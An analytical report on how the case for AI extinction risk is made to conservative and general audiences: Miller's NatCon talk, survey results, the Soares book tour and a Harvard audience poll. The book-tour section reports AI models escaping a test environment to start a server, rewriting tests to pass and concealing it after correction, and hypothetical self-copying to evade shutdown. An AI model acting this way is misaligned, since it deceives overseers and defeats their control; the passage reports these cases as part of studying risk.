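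Miller began his argument about work by comparing AI to immigration. He said conservatives want to keep out millions of people who would take their jobs and not share their traditions, yet the administration was "giddy with delight" about alien intelligences growing in American data centres. He said these won't assimilate, marry or go to church, "but they will take our jobs". The comparison will repel many people who aren't national conservatives. But its technical point, that software can copy itself much faster than any population can grow, matters to the argument about loss of control.

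Miller then made a more careful economic argument. Economists expect new technology to create new jobs, but Miller replied that an AI able to do anything a person can do would learn those jobs before people did. The AI companies' remedy is a vast welfare state funded from their profits. Miller put the bill at $20 trillion a year, or roughly $59,000 for every American, and asked how long the companies would keep paying: "For generations? Forever?" He said husbands would stop being breadwinners and every child would become a ward of the state.

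This is probably the best passage in the talk. Wynton Hall, who sat on the same panel as Miller, has warned War Room's audience that fear of AI job losses helps the cause of redistribution. Miller avoids this problem by presenting redistribution as the companies' plan and as the thing to fear. His argument also comes close to the researchers' own concern. People who live on payments from a few companies have no way to make those companies keep paying, so they have lost control of their future even if no machine ever disobeys its makers. One reader who is unsympathetic to national conservatism thought the point about relying on Big Tech's goodwill should appeal even more to the left.

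Miller then turned to marriage. He disclosed that he advises a matchmaking company that uses AI, and distinguished its narrow software from superintelligence. He said the big companies want people to have their most intimate relationships with machines. An artificial partner would know everything, he argued, and "no mere human would seem worthy" after it. He also predicted artificial wombs and robot nannies.

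Miller turned to religion last. He quoted Pope Leo XIV on human dignity, then described AI developers as liberal atheists with "a god-shaped hole in their souls". He said they fill it with faith in a "sand-god", so called because silicon chips are made from sand. Such a god, he argued, could offer no love, mercy or salvation, but might well command people to have no other gods before it. Glenn Beck had said something similar about Sam Altman, but Miller applied it to the whole industry.

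Not all four of these arguments would hold up if AI promoted conservative values. A company could train a tutor on scripture and the Federalist Papers, and the complaint about education would lose most of its force. A commenter who had read press excerpts from the conference asked whether the right's anger would outlast an AI that "bends the knee and preaches reactionary gospel". The complaint about work would still apply, because such an AI could do a bricklayer's job, and so would most of the complaint about marriage. A speaker who wants listeners to oppose superintelligence whoever builds it should rely on the arguments about work and marriage.

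### A race off a cliff

Miller then addressed the objection that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. He said the arms race comparison is wrong because superintelligence would be a third player rather than a weapon, and the only player to win. He described the two countries as "racing off a cliff" and said they can both stop once both see the danger. He argued that neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban, because secretly building superintelligence would be suicide.

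Max Tegmark gave Beck's audience much the same answer a few weeks later, but Miller's has more structure, and a little algebra shows where it could fail. Suppose a government thinks it would keep control of a superintelligence with probability *p*. Keeping control is worth *W* to it, losing control costs *L*, and a world in which nobody builds one counts as zero. If the other side refrains, the expected value of cheating is

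*pW* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is negative only when *p* is below *L*/(*W* + *L*). If losing control is ten times as bad as winning is good, the temptation disappears once the government puts its chance of keeping control below about 91%. A government that trusts its engineers at 95% will still cheat. Miller's own revolver with one round in it gives *p* = 5/6, or 83%, and that is enough to tempt a leader who thinks losing control only four times as bad as winning is good.

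Miller's four arguments about society help him here. If even an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) would ruin work, marriage and faith, then *W* is negative, and no American conservative should want to win, whatever the odds. "An American-made ASI would ruin everything we value in America," he said. But the Chinese leadership has to reach the same conclusion. Miller suggested persuading Xi Jinping that the Communist Party would be handing its power to an "ASI-emperor". That argument works only if Xi doubts that his engineers can control an ASI, so the case for a treaty depends on the control problem, which Miller had discussed for about two minutes.

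He also asked for strict treaties and "the will to enforce them aggressively", but enforcement would be unnecessary if nobody were tempted to cheat. He needed to claim only that fear of losing control makes cheating less attractive and a treaty easier to police.

### In the room

Miller describes the talk as "pretty successful". He says he got many good questions, the approaches from conservative media, and three days of conversations that taught him which arguments do and don't work with conservatives, nationalists and Christians. He doesn't say which arguments those were. His impression comes mainly from people who chose to come up and talk to him, so it is decent evidence that the talk got attention but very little evidence that it persuaded the audience.

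Nguyen, who reported from the conference, wrote in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that nearly half the panels dealt with technology and almost every speaker was deeply suspicious of the industry. The threat of Chinese dominance didn't sway them. Michael Toscano, who runs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, said the government was asking Americans to give up "a happier future for your children and grandchildren" in order to beat China. When Steve Bannon said in his closing remarks that he didn't want Silicon Valley making decisions for the American people, the crowd burst into applause.

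Miller was therefore speaking to people who already agreed with much of what he said. He may have given them new reasons, or moved superintelligence up their list of complaints, but we can't tell from a warm reception there how a retired couple in Ohio listening to Beck would respond to the same speech. Conference-goers who dismiss the China argument are a political elite of sorts, and researchers put that argument to ordinary conservatives only in the focus groups of 2026.

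A speaker who criticises AI as a false religion can lose control of the argument, because an executive can accept the charge of idolatry, apply it to his competitors, and keep building AI. Hours after his talk, Miller stood up at another session and told Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software and defence contractor Palantir, that the AI industry shares "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". Sankar calmly agreed with the religious criticism, saying that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled "the God-shaped hole in their heart" with a belief in artificial general intelligence. He then described AI as a tool for hard-working Americans that would promote their values.

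Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who also spoke at NatCon, told Nguyen that people can sensibly discuss how to make chatbots safer for children, but that there is little to discuss if their real aim is "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". Ball is optimistic about AI, and someone who thinks it may kill everyone will disagree with him about what response is proportionate. Still, Miller had asked for something very like the war Ball describes. He wanted superintelligence shut down worldwide, called it Evil with a capital letter, and told the audience to treat its developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

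### The quarrel over stigma

The sharpest criticism came from people who share Miller's fear of superintelligence. In the talk, he had said that "tech bros, AI devs, VCs, Rationalists, and effective accelerationists" worship the coming superintelligence. Miller had posted his text on the website of the rationalists, the community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and produced much of the early thinking about losing control of AI.

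Kaj Sotala, a member there, wrote under Miller's post that he had expected to applaud it. He liked the idea of addressing conservatives in terms they value. But he said much of the talk consisted of "demonizing anyone associated with building AI, including much of the AI safety community itself". A listener convinced by it would discount the people who have worked hardest on the problem.

Miller replied that regulation and treaties won't be enough and that campaigners "need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI", because stigma is their main source of social power. He thought technical safety research had no chance of slowing the companies down and often served to make them look responsible. He said many rationalists are naive and "being played by bad actors in the AI industry".

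Sotala granted that stigma might be a sensible strategy, but he couldn't reconcile Miller's wish to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue with a speech that presented AI as something liberals do to conservatives. A liberal who heard the speech might decide to support AI for that reason. Miller answered that each audience needs its own appeal: the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage for conservatives, economic inequality for liberals. Sotala agreed, but said that this didn't require presenting anyone as an enemy. He drafted an alternative passage on marriage, telling conservatives that AI companions have become so worrying that even liberals are alarmed, and that "on this issue, they are with us".

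Sotala has the stronger argument on this point. Choosing topics to suit the audience is ordinary courtesy and doesn't commit the speaker to anything he would have to hide from others. But Miller went further, closing with a warning that lobbyists were persuading the administration to let "our political enemies" summon demons. The speech also reached people outside the conference, which posted it on YouTube, and The Verge reported his remarks to readers who are mostly not national conservatives.

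The objection about rationalists also stands. Joe Allen had recently interviewed Nate Soares, whose institute Yudkowsky co-founded. A War Room listener who accepted Miller's list would have grounds to distrust Soares, the guest best able to supply the step that Miller left out. A defender pointed out that the talk relies on ideas from the safety community and prepares listeners for people like Soares. That is true of the section on survival, and it makes the line about rationalists look more careless, since Miller could have dropped that one word without weakening the speech.

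Sotala also disputed Miller's claim that "the big AI companies" want people's closest relationships to be with machines, saying he had seen no sign of this in general. Elon Musk's xAI sold flirtatious companions, and Sotala half conceded that the claim applied to Meta after another commenter brought up Mark Zuckerberg's plans. But OpenAI had seemed surprised by how attached its users had become to one of its models. Miller's claim was too broad to describe the whole industry in September 2025. It did fit xAI, but Musk had built his chatbot to be "anti-woke" and was not a Bay Area leftist.

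It is harder to say whether stigma works. Human cloning, Tegmark's example, suggests that moral horror can keep people from developing a technology. But some of the most persuasive critics of the AI companies, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work for them, and an employee with doubts may find it harder to speak up before an audience that regards him as a traitor. Neither Miller nor his critics had any evidence about which effect is larger.

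Another reader asked whether Miller really opposed atheism and transhumanism, and thought it disrespectful and manipulative to talk as if he did. Miller said he had been an atheist for decades and now calls himself an agnostic, because he thinks there is a slight chance that we live in a simulation. He doesn't object to embryo screening or gradual genetic improvement, and opposes transhumanism only where it has turned into contempt for human beings as they are. None of this directly contradicts the talk, but a Christian who heard him speak of "apostates to our faith" would assume he shared that faith, and might feel tricked on finding out he didn't. Saying plainly, "I'm not a believer, but I think you are right about idols" would have been safer, and perhaps more striking.

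### Putting such language to voters

A few months later, researchers tested some comparable language on voters. In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that promotes marriage and family life, published *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. It used a national sample and larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Toscano and Stone don't give the interview dates, but they designed the survey in response to a presidential order of December 2025, so the interviews probably took place around the turn of the year.

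They showed people five statements by public figures, in random order and without names. In a November 2025 message, Pope Leo asked those who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work" so that their systems reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life. Senator Josh Hawley, in a statement from the week of NatCon, said that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and installs a rich and powerful elite. He also spoke about AI and unemployment at the conference. Marc Andreessen called AI quite possibly the best thing our civilization has ever created and its development a moral obligation. The other two statements came from Altman, on the benefits of faster science, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, on cutting red tape.

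| Statement by | Agree | Disagree | Neither | Agree minus disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | 60% | 8% | 32% | +52 |
| Josh Hawley | 44% | 18% | 38% | +26 |
| Sam Altman | 38% | 18% | 44% | +20 |
| David Sacks | 35% | 21% | 44% | +14 |
| Marc Andreessen | 32% | 31% | 37% | +1 |

The neutral shares for the pope, Hawley and Andreessen appear in *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026) in The Washington Stand, the news site of the Family Research Council, a Christian lobbying group. The neutral share for Altman and for Sacks is the remainder after subtracting the other shares.

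Toscano and Stone don't break these answers down by vote, so we can't tell from their results how many Trump voters agreed with the pope, Hawley or Andreessen, or how well such language works on the right.

The overall figures show that a majority will accept a moral demand on AI builders, and that more people agree than disagree with Hawley's hard populist language. They can't show that a religious frame works better than an economic one, because the statements differ in much more than their frame. The pope's statement doesn't mention God, and it is hard to disagree with, because a respondent would have to say that engineers should not exercise moral judgement. Even an accelerationist could agree with it without changing what they do. Hawley accuses a whole technology of undermining America, so 44% agreement with him is arguably more impressive than 60% for the pope. To compare frames properly,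 researchers would have to write one claim in two ways and show each version to a different random group.

Agreement with the statements also doesn't show that they persuaded anyone, because nobody measured what respondents thought beforehand. Many were already hostile to AI. In the same survey, 36% called AI "a big threat" and 35% called it "concerning", so 71% had a negative view. Only 44% agreed with Hawley, so at least 27% of all voters had a negative view of AI but didn't agree with him. Miller's talk of traitors and Evil is much stronger than Hawley's language, and Toscano and Stone didn't test anything like it. None of the five statements mentions superintelligence or extinction.

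Leaving out the names was sensible because it isolated the words, but a listener always knows who is talking. An Economist/YouGov survey covered by National Catholic Reporter put Leo's net favourability 54 points above Trump's, so his name probably helps with the general public, though it may not with Trump's supporters. Rasmussen Reports' *Pope Leo Needs Trump to Tame AI* complained that *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo's 2026 letter to the church on AI, embraced a liberal and internationalist agenda, including on global warming, and said the pope needs to learn to speak the language of Trump's voters.

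In the same survey, 38% of parents registered to vote worried about what AI would do to their children's job prospects, and 26% worried about passing on their religious practice. These are parents of all parties, and the question about religion didn't mention AI, but the gap suggests that Miller's argument about work would appeal to more people than his argument about the sand-god. The survey also found that 70% wanted AI companies held liable if a chatbot talked a depressed teenager into suicide, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. At least on liability, people seem as bothered by a small-scale loss of control as by harm to a child.

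Majorities of all voters backed legal liability for harm to children (about 80%), mandatory reporting of layoffs caused by AI (76%) and letting states regulate AI (62%). Toscano and Stone describe support as strong on both sides. In their experiment, each respondent considered one candidate whose party and position on AI were randomly assigned. Trump voters favoured Republicans who would make companies liable for harming children. They were roughly neutral nationally towards Republicans who wanted to stop states from regulating AI, but turned against them in the states Trump won most heavily and preferred them in Democratic states.

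The Institute for Family Studies' own summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, makes this sound simpler than it is. Another accelerationist policy in the experiment, faster permits for power plants that serve data centres, reduced support for Republican candidates in those states very little, if at all. Toscano and Stone also acknowledge that people are poor at predicting what would change their vote.

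The institute has taken a side in this debate. It campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws before it ran the survey, and Toscano told NatCon that racing China meant a barren future. He and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as possible, and mention that some respondents complained of a bias in favour of AI. A few complaints don't prove much, and the choice of quotations leaves more room for bias than the wording does. Andreessen's quotation is about as grandiose as praise of AI gets, and Altman's milder one did noticeably better. The brief calls Andreessen's plausibly a "net disagree" statement, although slightly more people agreed than disagreed.

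On May 7, 2026, the Institute for Family Studies and the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about a White House proposal to vet AI systems for safety before release. The institute's *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82% of voters supported it, including 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters. This is the institute's clearest result among voters on the right, but the president's name probably accounts for some of it. When the pollsters asked about safety testing for national security and for the well-being of families without presenting it as White House policy, Trump and Harris voters supported it equally.

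## The "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" book tour

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the United States on September 16, 2025, about two weeks after Geoffrey Miller's speech. Miller had spoken mostly about what superintelligence would do to people who survived it, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no one would survive. For the rest of the year the two of them, mostly Soares, explained the book on air to audiences that otherwise have little in common.

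Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025), MIRI said it wanted to get people talking, "not just policymakers and technical folks, but everyone". It also asked supporters to buy copies that week, because pre-orders and first-week sales count together towards the bestseller lists. The book reached the *New York Times* list, though nobody knows how much the supporters' purchases contributed.

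Soares went on Steve Bannon's War Room, CNN and ABC News Live within days of publication. Sam Harris (2025) had Soares and Yudkowsky on his podcast on publication day for the episode *Can We Survive AI?* The two also debated Oren Cass on the podcast of American Compass, a think tank that wants conservative economic policy to serve families, communities and industry. Two staff members of The American Conservative interviewed Soares for *Nate Soares Warns of Superintelligent AI*, which summarizes his view as the claim that building machines smarter than any human "likely ends humanity". The book's title omits "likely", but Soares tends to include it when he speaks.

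### How the argument sounds on air

Soares gave a compact version of the argument to Jon Bateman, who hosts a foreign policy podcast for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares splits it into three questions: how an AI would get the chance to kill us, why it would want anything at all, and why the things it wanted would involve our deaths.

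Soares starts with how companies make AI. Modern systems are "grown rather than crafted", he told Bateman, and on public radio he shortened this to "we just grow them". He explained the difference more fully to Yascha Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can usually trace the fault to a line of code and fix it. But when Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened a reporter, its code had no "threaten reporters" line that anyone could switch to false.

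This describes training well and takes ten seconds to say, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Soares compared training to breeding animals, where the breeder understands the pens but not the DNA. But breeders who had never heard of DNA produced the Labrador, which is very friendly to people. A listener who thinks of that needs some further reason to expect AI to turn out worse.

Soares's reason is that training produces aims nobody chose. His favourite story is about o1, a model that he says OpenAI trained mostly on maths puzzles. In a hacking test, o1 had to steal secret files from several servers, one of which the testers had forgotten to switch on. The model found a way out of the test environment, started the missing server and got the file from it. Its method was surprising, but it was still pursuing the file its testers had told it to get. Another example he gave Mounk fits the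 claim better. Programmers ask an AI to solve a problem, and it rewrites the tests to make them easier to pass. Some users report that when they told it to stop, it apologised, then did the same thing again and hid what it had done. Soares concluded that it "in some sense knows what its users want it to do" and does something else anyway.

That also partly answers the Labrador objection. People who expect AI to be friendly often argue that it picks up human values from human writing. Soares can reply that an AI can know what people want without wanting the same things.

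To explain how an AI could go from cheating on a test to killing everybody, he argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, some of which people are using. "The problem is not malice. The problem is utter indifference," he told Bateman, comparing this to how people who build a skyscraper don't hate the ants underneath. Cal Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* records Yudkowsky using the same comparison with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*. It seems to work well in conversation, because Bateman immediately offered his own version, that most of the harm people do to wildlife comes from taking its habitat.

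The last step in the argument is that humanity gets no second try. Alchemists poisoned themselves with mercury, and radiation probably killed Marie Curie, but other people learned from their mistakes and carried on. Soares said that humanity could work out how to build superintelligence safely if it had three retries, but that the first failure with a strong enough system would leave nobody able to learn from it.

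Each of these steps is open to dispute. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven and says the authors do not settle how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong ones would beat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. On a short show the audience mostly hears the analogies, which make the claims easy to picture but no more likely to be true.

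More time doesn't necessarily solve this. Mounk talked with Soares for about 86 minutes and asked good questions. But in a later interview with another guest, Mounk recalled that Soares had seemed too pessimistic and "basically thought AI is definitely going to try and kill us". Soares had told him that everyone's death was the *most likely* outcome, and on other shows he makes a point of denying that the AI would be out to get us. If an attentive host remembers the outcome as more certain and the AI as more hostile than Soares claimed, people listening in the car will probably remember the argument less accurately still.

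### Why not switch it off?

Bateman raised the obvious objection that we will be watching these systems as they grow, so we can pull the plug at any point. Soares agreed that people can learn a lot from weak systems whose misbehaviour fails. He said AIs had already made what look like escape attempts in the laboratory, though he added that they may have been playing a role. The trouble comes with the first system capable enough to succeed, because if it copies itself across the internet, shutting down one machine will no longer stop it.

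Bateman then suggested that an escaped AI would be like a drug cartel or a terrorist group, which governments know how to fight. Soares conceded that people might recover from some early escapes, but he also pointed to how people really behave. Ten years ago, he said, people assured him that nobody would ever let an advanced AI onto the internet, and that it would talk only to trained gatekeepers. Companies then put their AIs online as soon as they could. This is one of his better replies for a sceptical audience, because a listener can accept it without believing anything about superhuman minds. But the companies were being careless with systems that couldn't do much harm, and they might take more care with one that frightened them.

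This exchange was blunter on public radio. On WNYC's *Warnings From an AI Doomsayer*, Tiffany Hansen, standing in for Brian Lehrer on a New York call-in show, said she kept hearing that AI threatened her life, but what she saw was "something that's bumbling". She asked how two talking computers were going to kill her. Soares mentioned robots and an AI that manipulates people into making a virus, then said that nobody can predict the exact route. He said that if you play a chess master, it is hard to predict how you will lose but "easy for me to predict that you will lose".

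Chess favors his argument because both players see the whole board and the better one nearly always wins. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* counters that wars, elections and cultures may be too complex for anybody to predict and control, however clever they are, and that biology requires slow experiments that often fail. Soares gave Bateman a better comparison, of people in 1800 trying to guess how to fight a modern army. It allows for the messiness of the real world, and the side with better technology still wins. But that army had two centuries of experiments behind it, so the argument depends on how much faster a superintelligence could run its own.

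### A ban, as Cass and a radio audience saw it

The book's remedy is an international ban on the race to superintelligence. Public radio listeners and a conservative economist doubted it for different reasons.

On WNYC the subject came up when Marcia from Brooklyn, who had left programming decades ago because she disliked where it was heading, asked what laws to call for. Soares told her that a ban has to cover the whole planet, and that people could keep self-driving cars and medical AI. Another listener then texted that a world unable to deal with climate change or war would never manage this, and asked whether we should all just resign ourselves. That listener questioned whether anybody could get a ban, not whether it would be a good thing.

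Soares had offered some precedents before Hansen read the text message out. She had brought up Dolly the sheep as an example of a scare that came to nothing, and he replied that nothing came of it because humanity backed off from cloning people. Countries also agreed to stop using the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it began to recover. Max Tegmark used cloning in the same way when Glenn Beck asked him how to stop superintelligence. These cases show that bans can work, but they were easier because refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals and no large industry depended on human cloning. When the text message came, Soares argued instead that many people in Silicon Valley know they are gambling with their lives and Washington hasn't noticed yet.

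Cass needed more persuading. He is the chief economist of American Compass, and according to Bateman and Cass (2026), his long campaign for tariffs and worker protections anticipated and influenced many of Trump's policies. In American Compass' *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*, he pressed Yudkowsky and Soares on whether meaningful safeguards were possible, where a realistic boundary between risk and progress might lie, and how society should weigh the downsides of stopping against the consequences of continuing. The examples of cloning and the ozone layer don't help answer that last question.

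Soares's standard reply about the boundary, which he gave to both the WNYC audience and Bateman, is that stopping the race doesn't mean giving up ChatGPT, self-driving cars or narrow medical AI, and that governments would monitor advanced chips to make sure nobody used them to go further. This list of permitted products doesn't fully answer Cass's question about the boundary, because the chatbots Soares would let people keep came out of the same process he wants to halt. He also says that nobody knows where the dangerous threshold is. If so, a treaty would have to halt development well short of it to be safe, and the further short it stops, the more useful technology people give up.

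Soares compares AI with ordinary engineering to argue that its benefits don't justify the risk. He told Bateman that a city would close a bridge with a 25% chance of collapsing, whatever the benefits of keeping it open. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), he describes an aeroplane with no landing gear. Its builders plan to make some during the flight, think they have an 80% chance of succeeding, and invite everyone aboard, but nobody would get on. These comparisons work very well on listeners who have already heard that AI researchers give similar odds. Cass had good reason to question the odds themselves. In his column *A useful lesson in AI capabilities, and the misunderstandings thereof*, he had called a new OpenAI model's ability at maths and code "cool" and said that people who predict a broad replacement of human judgement have a long record of not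 understanding it. A reader of that column would doubt that AI will become capable enough to replace human judgement broadly, let alone cause a catastrophe.

Many general listeners felt the same way in the autumn of 2025. According to the description of another show, Pushkin's *Society Is Betting on AI and the Outcomes Aren't Looking Good*, the claim may seem extreme at a time of "AI slop" and talk of a bubble. Soares answered Mounk with an analogy about a horse that has learned to multiply. Someone complains that the horse can only multiply five-digit numbers when a calculator can handle twelve-digit ones, and overlooks the fact that a horse can multiply at all.

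Enforcement is an uncomfortable part of the argument. Bateman asked what should happen if a country such as North Korea secretly built a data centre and raced ahead. Soares said the first defence was every country's interest in its own survival, followed by monitoring and then sabotage of the kind the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme. Force would be a last resort, but he wanted governments to say openly that they would use it, because he thought superintelligence would be worse than nuclear war. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the book's list of "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes" and calls the programme "astoundingly casual authoritarianism".

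WNYC's listeners heard almost none of this, apart from a passing remark that countries might sabotage one another's projects. Hansen didn't ask about it, and Soares answered plainly when Bateman did. But someone who agreed to the ban after a few sentences on the radio may feel differently on learning about the airstrikes. Bateman also worried that a freeze would leave America ahead and everyone else stuck behind. Soares replied that other countries could catch up to today's technology, and that America might even let them use its chips remotely. A foreign policy audience might find that generous, but a nationalist audience would think it gave away America's lead and would prefer the freeze that worried Bateman.

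### The case for bluntness

Before the tour, Soares explained in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) why he wouldn't lead with something milder. He says listeners will treat the idea that AI might kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, and are more likely to see it as an obvious and serious problem if the speaker does. Milder substitutes also arouse suspicion, because people can tell when the stated worry doesn't match the proposed remedy. He recalls a dinner at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping us out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares adds that he is defending blunt content, and that an arrogant tone can still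 put people off.

His main evidence was praise for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. That rate is impressive, but national security professionals think about disasters for a living and may be more receptive than most people to a warning about a new one. He also says that few of the famous people they emailed cold replied, that most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who liked the book in private would yet endorse it in public.

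Soares also drew on the failure of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. One of its drafters thought the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid. Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance were saying that regulation would help China or protect big companies, and Soares took this to mean they had never understood that anybody was talking about extinction. He acknowledges that he and the drafter each found support for what they already believed.

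Soares reads other Republican remarks the same way. After Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if that seemed to be happening. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going. His answer can fairly be read as commitment to the race, as some of Soares's friends read it, or as a sign that he was finally considering the real problem, as Soares did.

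People who share much of Soares's concern objected to *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* in replies to its forum copy. One asked who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it if the bill had been stronger, and said the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that, as far as he could remember, he had expected his advice to make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, which is a more modest claim than that bluntness wins votes. The same critic thought Washington had warmed to the subject almost entirely because AI had improved, which would explain the friendly officials as well as courage does. An alignment researcher at OpenAI wrote that radicals often set back the causes they support. A reader from outside the field described how ordinary people hear about the risk, realise they can't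 influence it, and lose interest. Other researchers later tested whether talk of extinction moves people to act.

Another reply took the view of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at about 25%. Such a person may think the race is reckless but be unable to say honestly "this should stop", because some ways of stopping it could make things worse. Soares advises people to say what they believe, but many researchers don't share his beliefs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander reports that he asked MIRI why he should fund it ahead of better-connected groups, and it answered "moral clarity". Alexander counts himself among the majority in AI safety who are uncertain and confused, so he would be pretending if he spoke on the radio with Soares's certainty.

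A blunt warning also gives listeners a reason to look at the speaker's record. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) mentions that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", and compares the book to past failed prophecies, including the Y2K computer bug. Soares has a good answer on Y2K: programmers noticed the problem and worked hard to fix it. That answer doesn't cover the nanotechnology prediction, because the danger never arrived and there was nothing to fix. The reviewer adds, fairly, that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

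Soares had hoped that politicians, journalists and "your neighbor" would take extinction seriously by the end of 2025. In 2026, he was the guest on *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. According to its introduction, people had started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties and "just stopped talking about the end of the world".

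### An evening at Harvard

The tour produced one attempt to measure belief. On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke at a public book event at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, moderated. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

Soares talked for about 13 minutes. He and Kestin then spoke for roughly 35 minutes, with Kestin raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Around 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after responses of 89 people.

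The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate the average, which rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this can overstate the change because the ranges are twenty points wide and a median can only jump from one to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down.

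How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

(One other person, who had heard nothing before, also moved up.) So 60% of those with a little familiarity raised their estimate and none lowered it. If movement in either direction were equally likely, all nine people who moved would move up only once in 512 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. Chance could easily explain the experts' result, since two people would both move down one time in four. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the objections, such as whether AI trained on human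 writing is better placed to understand human values, but they call the result tentative.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answers also rose, from 17% to 28%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

This is better evidence than applause, and the pattern among newcomers is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain AI risk to strangers. But this audience was unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and their average estimate was about 50% before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though their question was not conditional on companies going ahead unimpeded. Only about half the room completed both surveys, and people who left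 early or didn't bother to respond may have been less impressed.

There was no control group either. Attendees took the second survey about an hour after the first, with the speaker still in the building, and some may have moved up a range out of politeness or because they could see the purpose of the event. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and say that anonymity reduces it. A comparison group that heard a different talk between the two surveys would have shown how much of the rise came from Soares's argument, and a follow-up a month later would have shown whether it lasted. Attendees also reported their prior familiarity only after the event, when those who had just learned a great deal might well have rated it lower.

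Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people who analysed the results, so he had an obvious interest in the outcome. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the two analysts reported the experts' fall as well as the newcomers' rise. The study doesn't test his case for bluntness, because nobody in the room heard a gentler version.

The survey offers very little evidence about conservative audiences. It asked people whether they were students, academics, retired and so on, but not which party they supported. The organisers had also advertised the event mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a Cambridge bookshop's mailing list, which were unlikely to include many of Glenn Beck's listeners.

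## Shows made or sponsored to explain AI risk to the general public

ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, sponsored an episode of SciShow, a science channel on YouTube. The episode drew 1.8 million views. By comparison, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares at Harvard.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story from the spring of 2026, everything on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. Viewers of sponsored videos also heard the case from somebody they already liked to watch, much as Glenn Beck's listeners heard it from Beck.

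For about ten years before this, wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. They also paid to train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and founded the research group Palisade, told a gathering of video creators that there was now plenty of research and too few people to explain it. He said the field's technical words mean nothing to the public. He tells strangers in bars and Ubers "I think we might all die", and finds they want to hear more.

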